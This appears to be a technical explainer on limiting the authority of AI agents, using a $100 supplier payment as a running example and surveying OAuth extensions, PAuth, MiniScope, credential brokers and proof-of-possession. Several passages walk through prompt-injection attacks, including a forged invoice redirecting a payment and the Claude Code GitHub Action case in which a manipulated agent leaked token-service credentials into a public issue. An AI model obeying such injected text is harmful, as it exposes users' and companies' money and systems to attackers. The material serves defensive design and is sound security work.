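The researchers simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the agents shared one broad bearer token, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each access decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

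The contrast between 8,100 and 1.5 depends on the size of the environment Dantuluri and Sundi simulated and the size of the subtasks they assigned, respectively. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that a hijacked sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the environment. The test shows that the broker enforces narrow limits once someone has set them, but not how to derive those limits from a request like Alice's. It also didn't use a live model. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

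One attack succeeded, as expected. An attacker who could present the victim agent's workload identity could also use its stolen token. The protection is therefore only as good as the system that issues those identities, and it works best when each agent has its own. If a company tied tokens to a certificate that several agents share, like the one for Red Hat's gateway, the certificate couldn't stop one of those agents from using another's token.

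## Can access be made as narrow as the user's request?

Alice asked her agent to make one $100 payment to one supplier, but the agent can pay up to $200 to anyone, even when the token names both Alice and the agent.

To close this gap, Acme needs a format that can express what Alice asked for and a reliable way to fill it in. Several suitable formats exist, but filling them in correctly is harder.

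### Five ways to limit one payment

An ordinary scope names an operation but not its details, such as the amount and recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the operation the operator and the details the operands. Acme could define a scope like `payments.create.max100`, but it would need a separate scope for every combination of supplier and amount, which would soon become unmanageable. An audience limit prevents the token from being used in the contract system but still allows any payment at payments.acme.com.

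Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that NIST points to, can include the details. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details`, in which the client describes the access it wants as a structured object. If the supplier is a company called Birch Paper, Alice's payment could look like this. The object follows the IETF's own payment example, with a shortened account number:

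```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.acme.com"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00"},
  "creditorName": "Birch Paper",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02…8603"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1042"
}
```

If the authorization server approves this object and includes it in the access token, the payment system can compare each request with it and refuse a payment of $200 or one to another account. The payment system also has to record that the agent has used the authorization, or the agent could pay the $100 twice.

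Transaction tokens fix the details of a request after it arrives. A large service often consists of many small programs that pass a request along, and an attacker who finds the access token in one program's log could reuse it for a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token before passing the request on. The new token contains a unique ID and details such as the amount, and it doesn't work for another transaction or a changed amount. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines the format for use within one trusted domain, such as Acme's own systems. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds information about the agent, which the token service updates whenever one agent hands over to another. Transaction tokens don't protect Alice if her agent follows an attacker's instructions and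 requests $200 for a stranger, because they fix whatever details the agent requested.

A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, such as "amount at most $100". A service accepts the token only if every caveat is true. The issuer signs the original token with a secret key. Whoever adds a caveat signs it using the current signature as the key, then passes on only the new signature. A later holder can add more caveats but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier signature. Biscuit, a newer format, does the same with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without the issuer's secret key.

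Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the rule that delegation can only narrow access as a formula. A scope S has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. Combining two scopes gives:

**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

The permitted sets can only shrink, and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. But this limits only the agent that receives the narrower token. If Alice's agent adds a caveat before handing the payment to another agent, Alice's agent still has its own wider token. To limit Alice's agent, Acme has to add the caveats before that agent gets the token.

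The table shows what an agent under an attacker's control could still do if the payment system enforces each form correctly.

| Form | Content for Alice's payment | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scope | `payments.create` | Pay anyone up to $200 |
| Audience limit | payments.acme.com | Pay anyone up to $200, but use no other system |
| Authorization details | $100 to Birch Paper's account | Repeat the payment, unless the system records the first one |
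| Transaction token | The details of whatever payment the agent requested | Pay anyone up to $200 |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | At most $100, to Birch Paper's account only | Make several such payments, unless the system keeps a total |

Authorization details and caveats are narrow enough for Alice's request, but both need Birch Paper's account number. If the agent copies it from invoice 1042, an attacker who forged the invoice could supply their own account number, and the token would authorize a payment to the attacker. Acme's supplier records would be a safer source.

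### Turning the request itself into a limit

Authorization details also require specific values, such as a payment amount, before the agent requests access. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to transfer a quarter of her Citi balance to Chase. The amount is unknown until Citi returns the balance. A task with several such steps would need a new authorization at each one, which is close to asking the user to approve every call.

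They also distinguish a general limit from permission for one task. If a policy caps payments at $500 and the user asks for a payment of $100, the agent shouldn't be able to pay $499. Likewise, the $200 limit on Alice's agent is a maximum for all its tasks and doesn't mean she agreed to pay $200 this time.

In PAuth, each service works out which calls the user's request implies. The main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

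1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it.
2. Both banks receive the text and descriptions of the available tools.
3. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
4. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the payment to Citi. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural language slice. It specifies the recipient, the amount (balance ÷ 4) and the condition (balance > 1,000).
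5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
6. The agent requests the payment and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and accepts only a payment of $300 to the Citi account.

If the agent requests $301 or names someone else as the recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow that particular payment.

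Only step 3 uses a model, and that model can't read web pages or files, so a hidden instruction in an invoice wouldn't reach it. It does read descriptions of tools from other services, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test a malicious one. If the program breaks the rules of the restricted language, Chase's server has the model try again up to twice. If those attempts also fail, the server asks the user before authorizing anything.

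For Alice's request, a slice could look like this:

```
let account = suppliers.get_account("Birch Paper")
payments.create(account, 100, "Invoice 1042")
```

The agent couldn't substitute another account, because the account number has to arrive in an envelope signed by the supplier system. If the number came only from the invoice text, PAuth would treat it as unpredictable and ask Alice to approve the payment.

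### What the PAuth experiment tested

Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 100 tasks. Most came from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks for studying prompt injection, and five were new shopping tasks. The researchers ran each task correctly, then issued 634 altered calls in total. These changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a budget limit.

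| | Original wording | Wording completed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that finished without asking the user | 71 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Altered calls that PAuth stopped | 634 of 634 | 634 of 634 |

The other 29 original tasks either lacked a detail or required the agent to find it in a file. One was to update next month's rent payment, but it didn't include the new amount. The completed version sets the amount to 1,200.

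The results were the same whether the tools ran inside AgentDojo or as separate MCP servers. GPT-4.1 did the main translations, and three other models also made no errors on smaller sets of tasks. Translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model and type of task.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary code can enforce a complete request precisely, but weaker evidence about the requests people write, because the researchers supplied the missing details. The altered calls also tested the final check rather than the translation. A stopped call goes to the user, who might approve it by mistake.

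Surapani and colleagues object that a slice can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They suggest that the agent fill in missing details and highlight them for the user before she signs the request. But this lets the agent help write the limit, so if it copied an account number from a forged invoice, Alice would have to catch it before signing.

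PAuth also requires each service to receive the text of the request and run a language model. If a service supports only OAuth, a company could put a trusted proxy in front of it to make the same checks. The protection would then depend on the proxy, which would hold the OAuth tokens.

### Choosing from the scopes that services already offer

Two simpler approaches keep existing scopes but select them for each task. A system can fit permissions to the agent's plan or match them to the meaning of the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (November 2026), covers both approaches.

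Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, fit permissions to the plan. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and ordinary code finds the narrowest set of scopes that covers them. This takes some calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, more than one scope can authorize 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope solves this problem:

**minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that the chosen scopes cover every planned call**

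Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope allows. The user can then refuse any missing scope or grant it once, for the current session, or permanently. Session permissions expire when the conversation ends. MiniScope holds the user's credentials and checks each call against the scopes she has granted.

The researchers also had language models choose the scopes. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 matched the solver's choice for 70 to 83% of requests, and open models for 20 to 34%. Newer models may do better, but the solver already finds the minimum set of scopes. Together with the permission checks, it adds only 1 to 6% to the running time.

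The same solver found excess permissions in six ChatGPT and Claude connectors in 2025. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when its tools needed only 32. It could modify and delete emails, although the interface labeled it read-only.

For Alice's request, MiniScope would leave out permission to read contracts, because the plan doesn't include reading one. It would still grant `payments.create`. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't prevent attacks that change a call's details within a granted scope, so it would allow a $200 payment to a stranger.

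The narrowest set of scopes also depends on how MiniScope measures cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their minimum is unique. One set might let an agent read a private file while another of equal cost lets it send data to an outside service, and counting operations wouldn't show which is safer.

Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can choose an unnecessarily intrusive plan. For example, Alice's agent might decide to check the price against the supplier's contract, and the solver would correctly find that this plan needs access to contracts. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing several adequate plans and choosing one that existing permissions cover. If G is the set of permissions granted and A(π) is the set that plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan with A(π) ⊆ G before asking for more.

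*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing access on the user's task. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent receives it and sends a copy to the authorization server. When the agent requests access to a tool, a model at that server decides whether the task calls for it.

Using GPT-4o, they tested this on artificial tasks with both suitable and unsuitable tool requests. These are the results for their own test set:

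| Tools that the task needs | Correct decisions | Suitable tools that the model approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

Most errors on the harder tasks were refusals of tools the agent needed. The model did better on three-tool tasks from a public dataset, where the requests named the required actions more directly. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are a better guide to which tasks are difficult than to current accuracy. The test also used randomly chosen unsuitable tools, so it doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker who picks a plausible one. As with MiniScope, approving the payment tool wouldn't limit the amount or recipient.

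### Who should write the limit?

Kasselman and colleagues do not specify how to turn a task into a list of permissions. The agent, a separate model, an administrator or the user could write that list.

The agent can identify the calls it intends to make, but it may have read malicious text before planning them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for broader access to Gmail, and she can refuse. The permission request protects her because the attack needs a new permission, but a hidden instruction in invoice 1042 could misuse the payment permission that Alice's plan already includes.

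Setting limits early can help. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets the maximum authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can receive only part of that authority. If Alice's agent had to commit to paying $100 to Birch Paper before opening the invoice, the invoice couldn't change the amount or the payee.

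Developers could also train agents to grant less access. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a trained model divided a land boundary dispute among three sub-agents. It gave them fewer tools and less access to files than the untrained model did, and they still completed the task. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. Training may reduce excess permissions, but a separate check still has to enforce the limit.

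A separate model can work from Alice's request without reading the invoice, as in PAuth and the system by El Helou and colleagues. It can still misinterpret an incomplete request or refuse something the task needs.

An administrator can set reliable outer limits but can't predict that Alice will want to pay Birch Paper $100 today. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore combines a maximum for each role, a classifier applied to the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Acme could use the list to stop an agent from reading contracts and emailing outsiders in the same task.

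Alice has the best claim to decide, because the request and the authority are hers. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, would have a user sign the scope, boundaries and time window before the agent starts. Her signature would prove what she approved, but not that she understood the page of JSON she was signing.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose translating ordinary instructions into structured permissions that people can review. For Alice's payment, the work could be divided like this:

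- An administrator sets the $200 maximum.
- A separate model drafts the authorization from her request before the agent reads the invoice.
- Ordinary code looks up the account in Acme's supplier records and checks the draft against the maximum.
- Alice confirms the amount and recipient.

This division gives each party a task it is well placed to do, although none of these studies tested the whole arrangement.

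### How often to ask the user

Many systems end by asking the user to approve something. People who see too many of these requests tend to approve them without reading them, a problem called consent fatigue.

In the PAuth test set, 44 of the 100 tasks required at least three tool calls and 26 required at least five. Users who had to approve every call would also have to check intermediate values they never chose, such as a balance or a cart total. Sharma and colleagues expect these users to turn on automatic approval, which removes the protection that approving each call provides.

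Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent that uses Gmail. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user simulated by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as with a separate permission for every operation. No real people took part, so the simulation doesn't show whether users would have noticed a bad request.

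MiniScope requires fewer approvals because each one covers more. With a session permission for payments, Alice wouldn't have to confirm every invoice, but the agent could also make a payment she hadn't requested. PAuth uses one approval of the task to authorize several exact calls, but Alice has to provide a complete request.

The question also needs enough detail to help Alice spot an attack, such as "Pay $200 to an account that doesn't belong to Birch Paper?" instead of "Allow this agent to make payments?" Zhou and Zhang recommend reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, so that the system asks again only when a request would expand access or is ambiguous.

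The system must also enforce what the user approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and can still deliver the summary to someone else. They express the requirement as:

**α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧**

The credentials and rules that implement an approved policy must allow only the effects that the policy permits. Formally, α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, where P is the policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules, E gives the effects they allow, α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. If Alice approves a $100 payment to Birch Paper, a token for `payments.create` fails this test because it also allows payments she didn't approve.

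### Tasks whose needs appear midway

Alice might instead ask the agent to find out why Birch Paper charged Acme twice and fix the problem. The agent might need bank records, emails or the contract, and it might end by requesting a refund or cancelling a payment, so nobody could list the exact permissions at the start. A macaroon or Biscuit that is too narrow for a later step can't be widened, so the agent would need a new token.

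Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing such a task in stages. The agent first gets limited permission to investigate, then looks for a solution within its existing access. If it needs more, it makes a separate request. Similarly, MCP's guidance is to start with minimal scopes and request others when needed. Parkinson and colleagues would also tell the agent which privileges each option requires while it is planning, so that it could choose a less powerful tool before being refused access.

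*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), an IETF draft extension to Rich Authorization Requests, could make the later requests easier. A service that refuses a call could return an authorization details object for the agent to use in its next authorization request. This would help an uncompromised agent recover, but an agent under an attacker's control could use the same process to request a payment to the attacker. The authorization server would still have to decide whether to grant that request.

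To make that decision, the system has to distinguish evidence from authority. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory may provide the address of a recipient the user has already approved, but an instruction in a document to copy in someone else can't authorize that person as a recipient. Likewise, Birch Paper's email could help explain the double charge, but a request in it to send money to a new account shouldn't expand the agent's permissions.

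Long tasks also need a shared record of what agents have already done. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each buys one item, so together they exceed the limit. A retry can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first one succeeded but its confirmation never arrived. A service can recognize a repeated request by its ID, but an agent that replans might use another tool or split the payment, so the new request no longer matches the first. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving the permitted quantity before a purchase and keeping it reserved until the outcome is known.

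In the double-charge case, Acme could first let the agent read the two payment records. If the agent then found that Acme owed Birch Paper a $20 correction, Alice could approve a payment of that amount to the account in Acme's supplier records, without giving the agent permission to make other payments.

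## Do short lifetimes and hidden credentials hold when the agent is manipulated?

A bearer token works for anyone who copies it. A thief could do little with a token that only permits a single $20 payment, but most tokens allow more than that. Companies mainly protect against theft by making tokens expire soon and keeping them where the model can't read them.

### How long a stolen token works

Anthropic's published figures for Claude Tag are enough to work out a worst case. An identity token lasts ten minutes, and nobody can revoke it sooner. Services that receive the token may allow another 60 seconds for clock differences. If the token is meant for AWS, AWS exchanges it for a credential that lasts an hour.

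Suppose a thief copies an AWS token as soon as Anthropic issues it, exchanges it at once, and exchanges it again just before it expires. If AWS accepts both exchanges, the thief has access for 10 + 60 = 70 minutes, or 71 with the clock tolerance. A program that makes ten calls a second could do a lot in that time:

| What the thief copies | How long access lasts | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
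| A gateway token, at the moment of issue | 10 minutes | 6,000 |
| An AWS token, exchanged once | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| An AWS token, exchanged at the start and end of its life | 70 minutes | 42,000 |
| A stored API key | Until someone notices and replaces it | No limit |

Even 6,000 calls would probably be enough to copy all of Acme's supplier contracts. Expiry mainly protects against a thief who finds an old token, for example in last week's log.

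An administrator who notices the theft has to act at the system that accepts the token. If she removes a gateway in Claude Tag's settings, Claude stops using it at once, but the stolen token still works there until it expires. She could set the gateway to refuse that token's ID, and Claude would request a new token after the first refusal. On AWS, Anthropic points administrators to the "Revoke active sessions" option, which ends the one-hour credentials early. It doesn't cancel the identity token, so she would also have to change the role's trust policy or wait for the token to expire.

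Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. Short lifetimes have an advantage when nobody has noticed that a token was stolen, because the token expires without anyone having to act.

### Cline's publishing key

An attack on Cline, an AI coding agent, shows what can happen when credentials don't expire. Cline's developers used another AI agent to sort the bug reports and requests that people posted on GitHub. On February 9, 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way for outsiders to manipulate that agent. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the developers merged a fix about 30 minutes later and deleted the vulnerable workflows the same day.

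Cline didn't revoke a key that the workflow had exposed, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. The key let its holder publish Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. On February 17, someone used it to publish a version that also installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it.

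A ten-minute token taken from the workflow would have expired at least a week before the attack. Cline has since switched its npm publishing to OIDC through GitHub Actions, so it no longer needs a stored key. But an attacker who controls a running job may be able to request a valid token and use it immediately.

### The Claude Code GitHub Action case

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs the company's coding agent inside a GitHub Actions job, where it can review code or label issues. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed how an outsider could use the action to take over a repository.

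The attack combined a faulty permission check with a credential that the agent could read:

1. By default, only people who could change the repository were supposed to be able to start the agent. But the check approved every GitHub App, a type of automated account, without looking at the app's permissions. Anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository.
2. The agent read the outsider's issue, which could contain instructions for the model.
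3. The job's environment held the address of GitHub's token service and a temporary credential for calling it. The agent could read both and copy them into the public issue.
4. With those two values, the attacker could request an identity token in the job's name.
5. Anthropic's server would exchange that identity token for an access token belonging to the Claude GitHub App. The access token could change the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

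Only one of the action's two modes also checked that a person had started the job. Anthropic used the other, vulnerable mode in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

RyotaK reported the faulty check on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring, by default, that a human start the job. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in total. Related problems took several more rounds of fixes between February and April, and RyotaK lists all of them as fixed in version 1.0.94.

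An attacker can sometimes use a narrow permission to gain a broader one. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and an attacker could get the agent to reveal a token that could edit issues but not code. The attacker could then wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help in an issue, and change the text before a second workflow with broader permissions read it and treated it as instructions. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

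### Why expiry didn't help

GitHub's identity tokens last about five minutes, but that didn't protect the repository, because the attacker could request new ones. Anthropic's server could verify the token's signature and confirm which repository and workflow it described. Those details were accurate, but the server couldn't detect from the token that an outsider had requested it.

When an attacker can request tokens, the worst case becomes:

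**length of access = time the attacker can request tokens + life of the identity token + life of the exchanged credential**

In Datadog's experiment, a script outside the job could keep requesting identity tokens for up to six hours. With a five-minute identity token and a one-hour AWS credential, access could last seven hours and five minutes. Cutting the identity token's lifetime to one minute would shorten access by only four minutes.

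Ending the job sooner would help more. The issue-sorting step in Anthropic's repository had a five-minute limit, which left an attacker little time to request tokens. But one token exchange would have been enough to add malicious code to the repository, and the code would have stayed there after every token had expired.

### A second way to reach the secrets

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude Code runs. Microsoft found that this protection didn't cover the agent's file-reading tool, which runs inside the main process. In a lab test, a manipulated agent used that tool to read and reveal the workflow's Anthropic API key. Neither the model's refusals nor GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets prevented this.

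An attacker could use this key to call Anthropic's models at the owner's expense, without first exchanging it for another credential, until the owner replaced it. Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked the tool's access to the sensitive files on May 5, in Claude Code 2.1.128.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an AI workflow should never combine all three of these:

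- input from people the operator doesn't trust
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change something or send information out.

An agent that only labels issues can follow the rule if it has no valuable secrets. Alice's agent can't, because it has to read a supplier's invoice, use the payment system and make a payment. Acme can still keep the credentials for those systems away from the agent.

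### Which theft each defence stops

| Defence | Theft that it stops | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Using an old copy of a token | Use a fresh copy, or request another token |
| Credential broker | Getting the model or its tools to reveal a token | Send requests through the broker, or break into it |
| Block on creating credentials | Using the agent's access to create a new key and take it away | Find a service that the block misses |
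| Proof of possession | Using a copied token on another machine | Copy the private key too, or send requests from the agent's machine |

### Credential brokers

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues states that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or the credentials for its tools. Yaron Sheffer had asked for this rule in his June 2026 review, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most exposed to prompt injection. In his reply, Bu proposed a separate component that would hold the credentials and could reject the model's requests.

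In the Claude Code case, the credential was in the environment around the model, not in the model's context, and a tool fetched it. The rule therefore has to keep the agent's commands and file access outside the boundary, as well as the model.

Claude Tag separates them with a credential broker called Agent Proxy. As Anthropic describes it, each Slack thread runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that holds no credentials. Every outgoing request passes through the proxy, which does one of three things:

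- If the destination matches a connection that an administrator set up, the proxy attaches the credential and forwards the request.
- If an administrator has only listed the destination as allowed, the proxy forwards the request without a credential.
- Otherwise, it blocks the request.

If invoice 1042 contained an instruction to reveal the payment token, the agent would have no token to reveal. It could still request a payment through the proxy, which would be misuse of valid access rather than credential theft.

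Similarly, when a company combines Google Cloud's Agent Identity with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's auth manager encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has a usable copy.

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an individual IETF draft that has since expired, compares three kinds of broker:

| Type | What the agent holds | Main weakness |
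|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No credential for the service | Every call takes an extra step, and all calls fail if the proxy does |
| Token minting | A short-lived token for the service | A manipulated agent can reveal the token |
| Wrapping | The real long-lived key, which the broker revokes later | The key keeps working if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends token minting wherever a service supports it, because the agent can then call the service directly. agentgateway (2026), which favours the proxy, objects that a short-lived token is still a reusable secret in an untrusted system. The objection is convincing for an agent that reads outsiders' text, because a temporary credential was enough to take over a repository in the GitHub case.

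An agent can bypass a broker if it finds a credential elsewhere and can reach the service directly. Hartman therefore recommends blocking direct connections with firewall rules and keeping the agent's environment disconnected from the store that holds the real credentials.

A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that stores companies' keys for many AI providers. Attackers put credential-stealing code in LiteLLM's software packages, and the wider campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials. Hartman's design reduces this risk by dividing the broker in two. One part decides whether to approve a request but can't read credentials, and the other handles credentials but accepts only signed approvals. An attacker who took over the second part could still steal any credentials it was handling.

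### Blocking requests for new credentials

A proxy hides the credentials it attaches to requests, but the agent still reads the replies. Suppose Alice's agent could create service account keys at Google Cloud. A hidden instruction could make it request one, and the proxy would attach a valid short-lived credential as usual. Google's reply would contain a new key that might work for years, and the agent could then reveal that key to the attacker.

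Anthropic therefore tells administrators not to let Claude's Google Cloud identity create credentials, since Claude could then obtain one that works outside Claude. Agent Proxy also blocks such requests by default, even if Google Cloud's own permissions would allow them. Anthropic's *Limits for federated cloud access* lists what the block refuses, including:

- all requests to services that deal in credentials, such as Secret Manager
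- requests whose names suggest that the reply contains a credential, such as those that begin with "generate" and end with "Token"
- requests to sign data or change who has access to a resource.

The block rejects all requests to some services, including Cloud Build and Google Kubernetes Engine, and any request that uses gRPC, a common format for calls between programs. A company that needs one of these has to turn the block off for that connection and rely on Google Cloud's permissions alone.

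Blocking requests by name is also imprecise. Anthropic had to make an exception for a database request called `generateConsistencyToken`, which doesn't return a credential. A request with an unexpected name might return a credential without being blocked. Anthropic calls the block "best effort" and says it doesn't replace narrow permissions.

Anthropic's limits for AWS include no such block. To test a new AWS connection, an administrator temporarily adds the address of AWS's token service to the list of allowed addresses, and Anthropic tells her to remove it afterwards. While the address is on the list, Claude can send the service any request. If the role may take on another role, Claude can request credentials for that other role and read them in its sandbox. The administrator can prevent this by denying the role permission to take on others, or by keeping the address off the list.

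### Tying a token to a key

Mutual TLS is one way to require proof of possession. The programs at both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they hold their private keys.

According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, agents on the Agent Runtime service are protected by default against token use outside their intended environment, and any attempt produces an error. Developers can turn the protection off if several agents have to share a token, but Google strongly discourages this.

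Mutual TLS can fail when a load balancer or gateway sits between the two programs. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) avoids this by putting a signed proof in each request. In Hartman's design, it works like this:

1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys and sends the public key to the broker.
2. The broker issues a token tied to that public key.
3. The program signs each request with the private key.
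4. The service checks both the token and the signature.

The service has to check the signature, and many services don't. According to agentgateway, API keys, GitHub personal access tokens and most OAuth tokens for online business software work without this check. For those services, Hartman's broker checks the signature itself, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

The location of the private key also matters. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, agents on Cloud Run, another of its hosting services, have the private key for these tokens in a file inside their container (the isolated environment where the agent's program runs). If a manipulated agent can read that file, it may be able to reveal both the key and the token. Kasselman and colleagues suggest protecting keys with a security chip, which makes them much harder to copy. An attacker who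 controls the agent could still send requests from its machine.

DPoP alone would not have prevented the GitHub takeover either. The attacker would have held the job's credential for requesting tokens, which works for anyone who has it. If GitHub had tied its identity tokens to keys, the attacker could have created a new key pair and requested a token for it. The protection has to begin with the credential the program uses to request its first token.

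### When the agent requests its own tokens

Some platforms let the running agent request identity tokens directly. Warp's *Federated identity tokens* describes a command that an agent can run during a task to get a signed token from Warp. The agent's script then exchanges the token for credentials at AWS or Google Cloud. This works with many outside systems without requiring a proxy to handle each one's requests.

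| | Claude Tag | Warp |
|---|---|---|
| Who requests the token | Agent Proxy, outside the sandbox | The running agent |
| Who chooses the audience | The administrator, through the connection settings | The agent |
| Life of the identity token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes to 3 hours, as the agent chooses (1 hour by default) |
| Where the token goes | To the receiving system, without passing through the sandbox | To the agent's own session |
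| Longest access from one stolen token, with a one-hour AWS credential | 70 minutes | 4 hours |

Warp correctly says that expiry limits the damage from a leaked token. But an attacker could use a hidden instruction to get the agent to run the same command again, with a different audience and the longest lifetime. The attacker could keep getting tokens for as long as the agent's session lasted.

The agent also chooses which details appear in the token's subject, such as the user, the run or the environment. Warp fills in the values, so a manipulated agent shouldn't be able to name another user. By default, the subject contains only the user or service account. If an administrator sets up an AWS role to accept that subject, every agent running under the same account can use the role, including one that only needs to summarize a web page. The administrator can also require the subject to name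 a particular environment, and exclude agents that read outsiders' text from that environment.

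## What limits an agent that misuses a valid token?

Suppose Alice's agent reads in invoice 1042 that Birch Paper has changed banks, and requests a $200 payment to the new account, which belongs to an attacker. Nobody has stolen a credential. The payment system sends the money because the token is valid, its scope covers payments, and the amount is within both Alice's limit and the agent's.

All of these checks worked correctly. Unless Acme has limited the token to a specific payment, the payment system has no record of what Alice asked for, so it can't compare the request with her instructions.

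### Why authentication misses the error

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) that could write debugging output to any file the user named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. A user named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

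Better authentication wouldn't have helped, because the operating system had correctly identified the program making the request, and that program did have permission. Hardy traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own license. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. He favors capabilities, references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records couldn't have supplied one for them.

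A service can prevent Tymshare's version of the problem by allowing only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take. That rule doesn't stop the payment in Alice's case, because the attacker uses a permission that Alice has.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the history of who delegated authority to whom from the history of where the content behind such a request came from. Alice's token covers only the first. To spot the attack, the payment system would also need a record that the account number came from an outsider's invoice. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk similarly draw a formal connection between freedom from these attacks and information-flow integrity, which concerns how untrusted inputs influence trusted results.

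A compiler keeps a file name separate from its own instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" whose weakness developers can reduce but perhaps never remove. He advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code outside the model.

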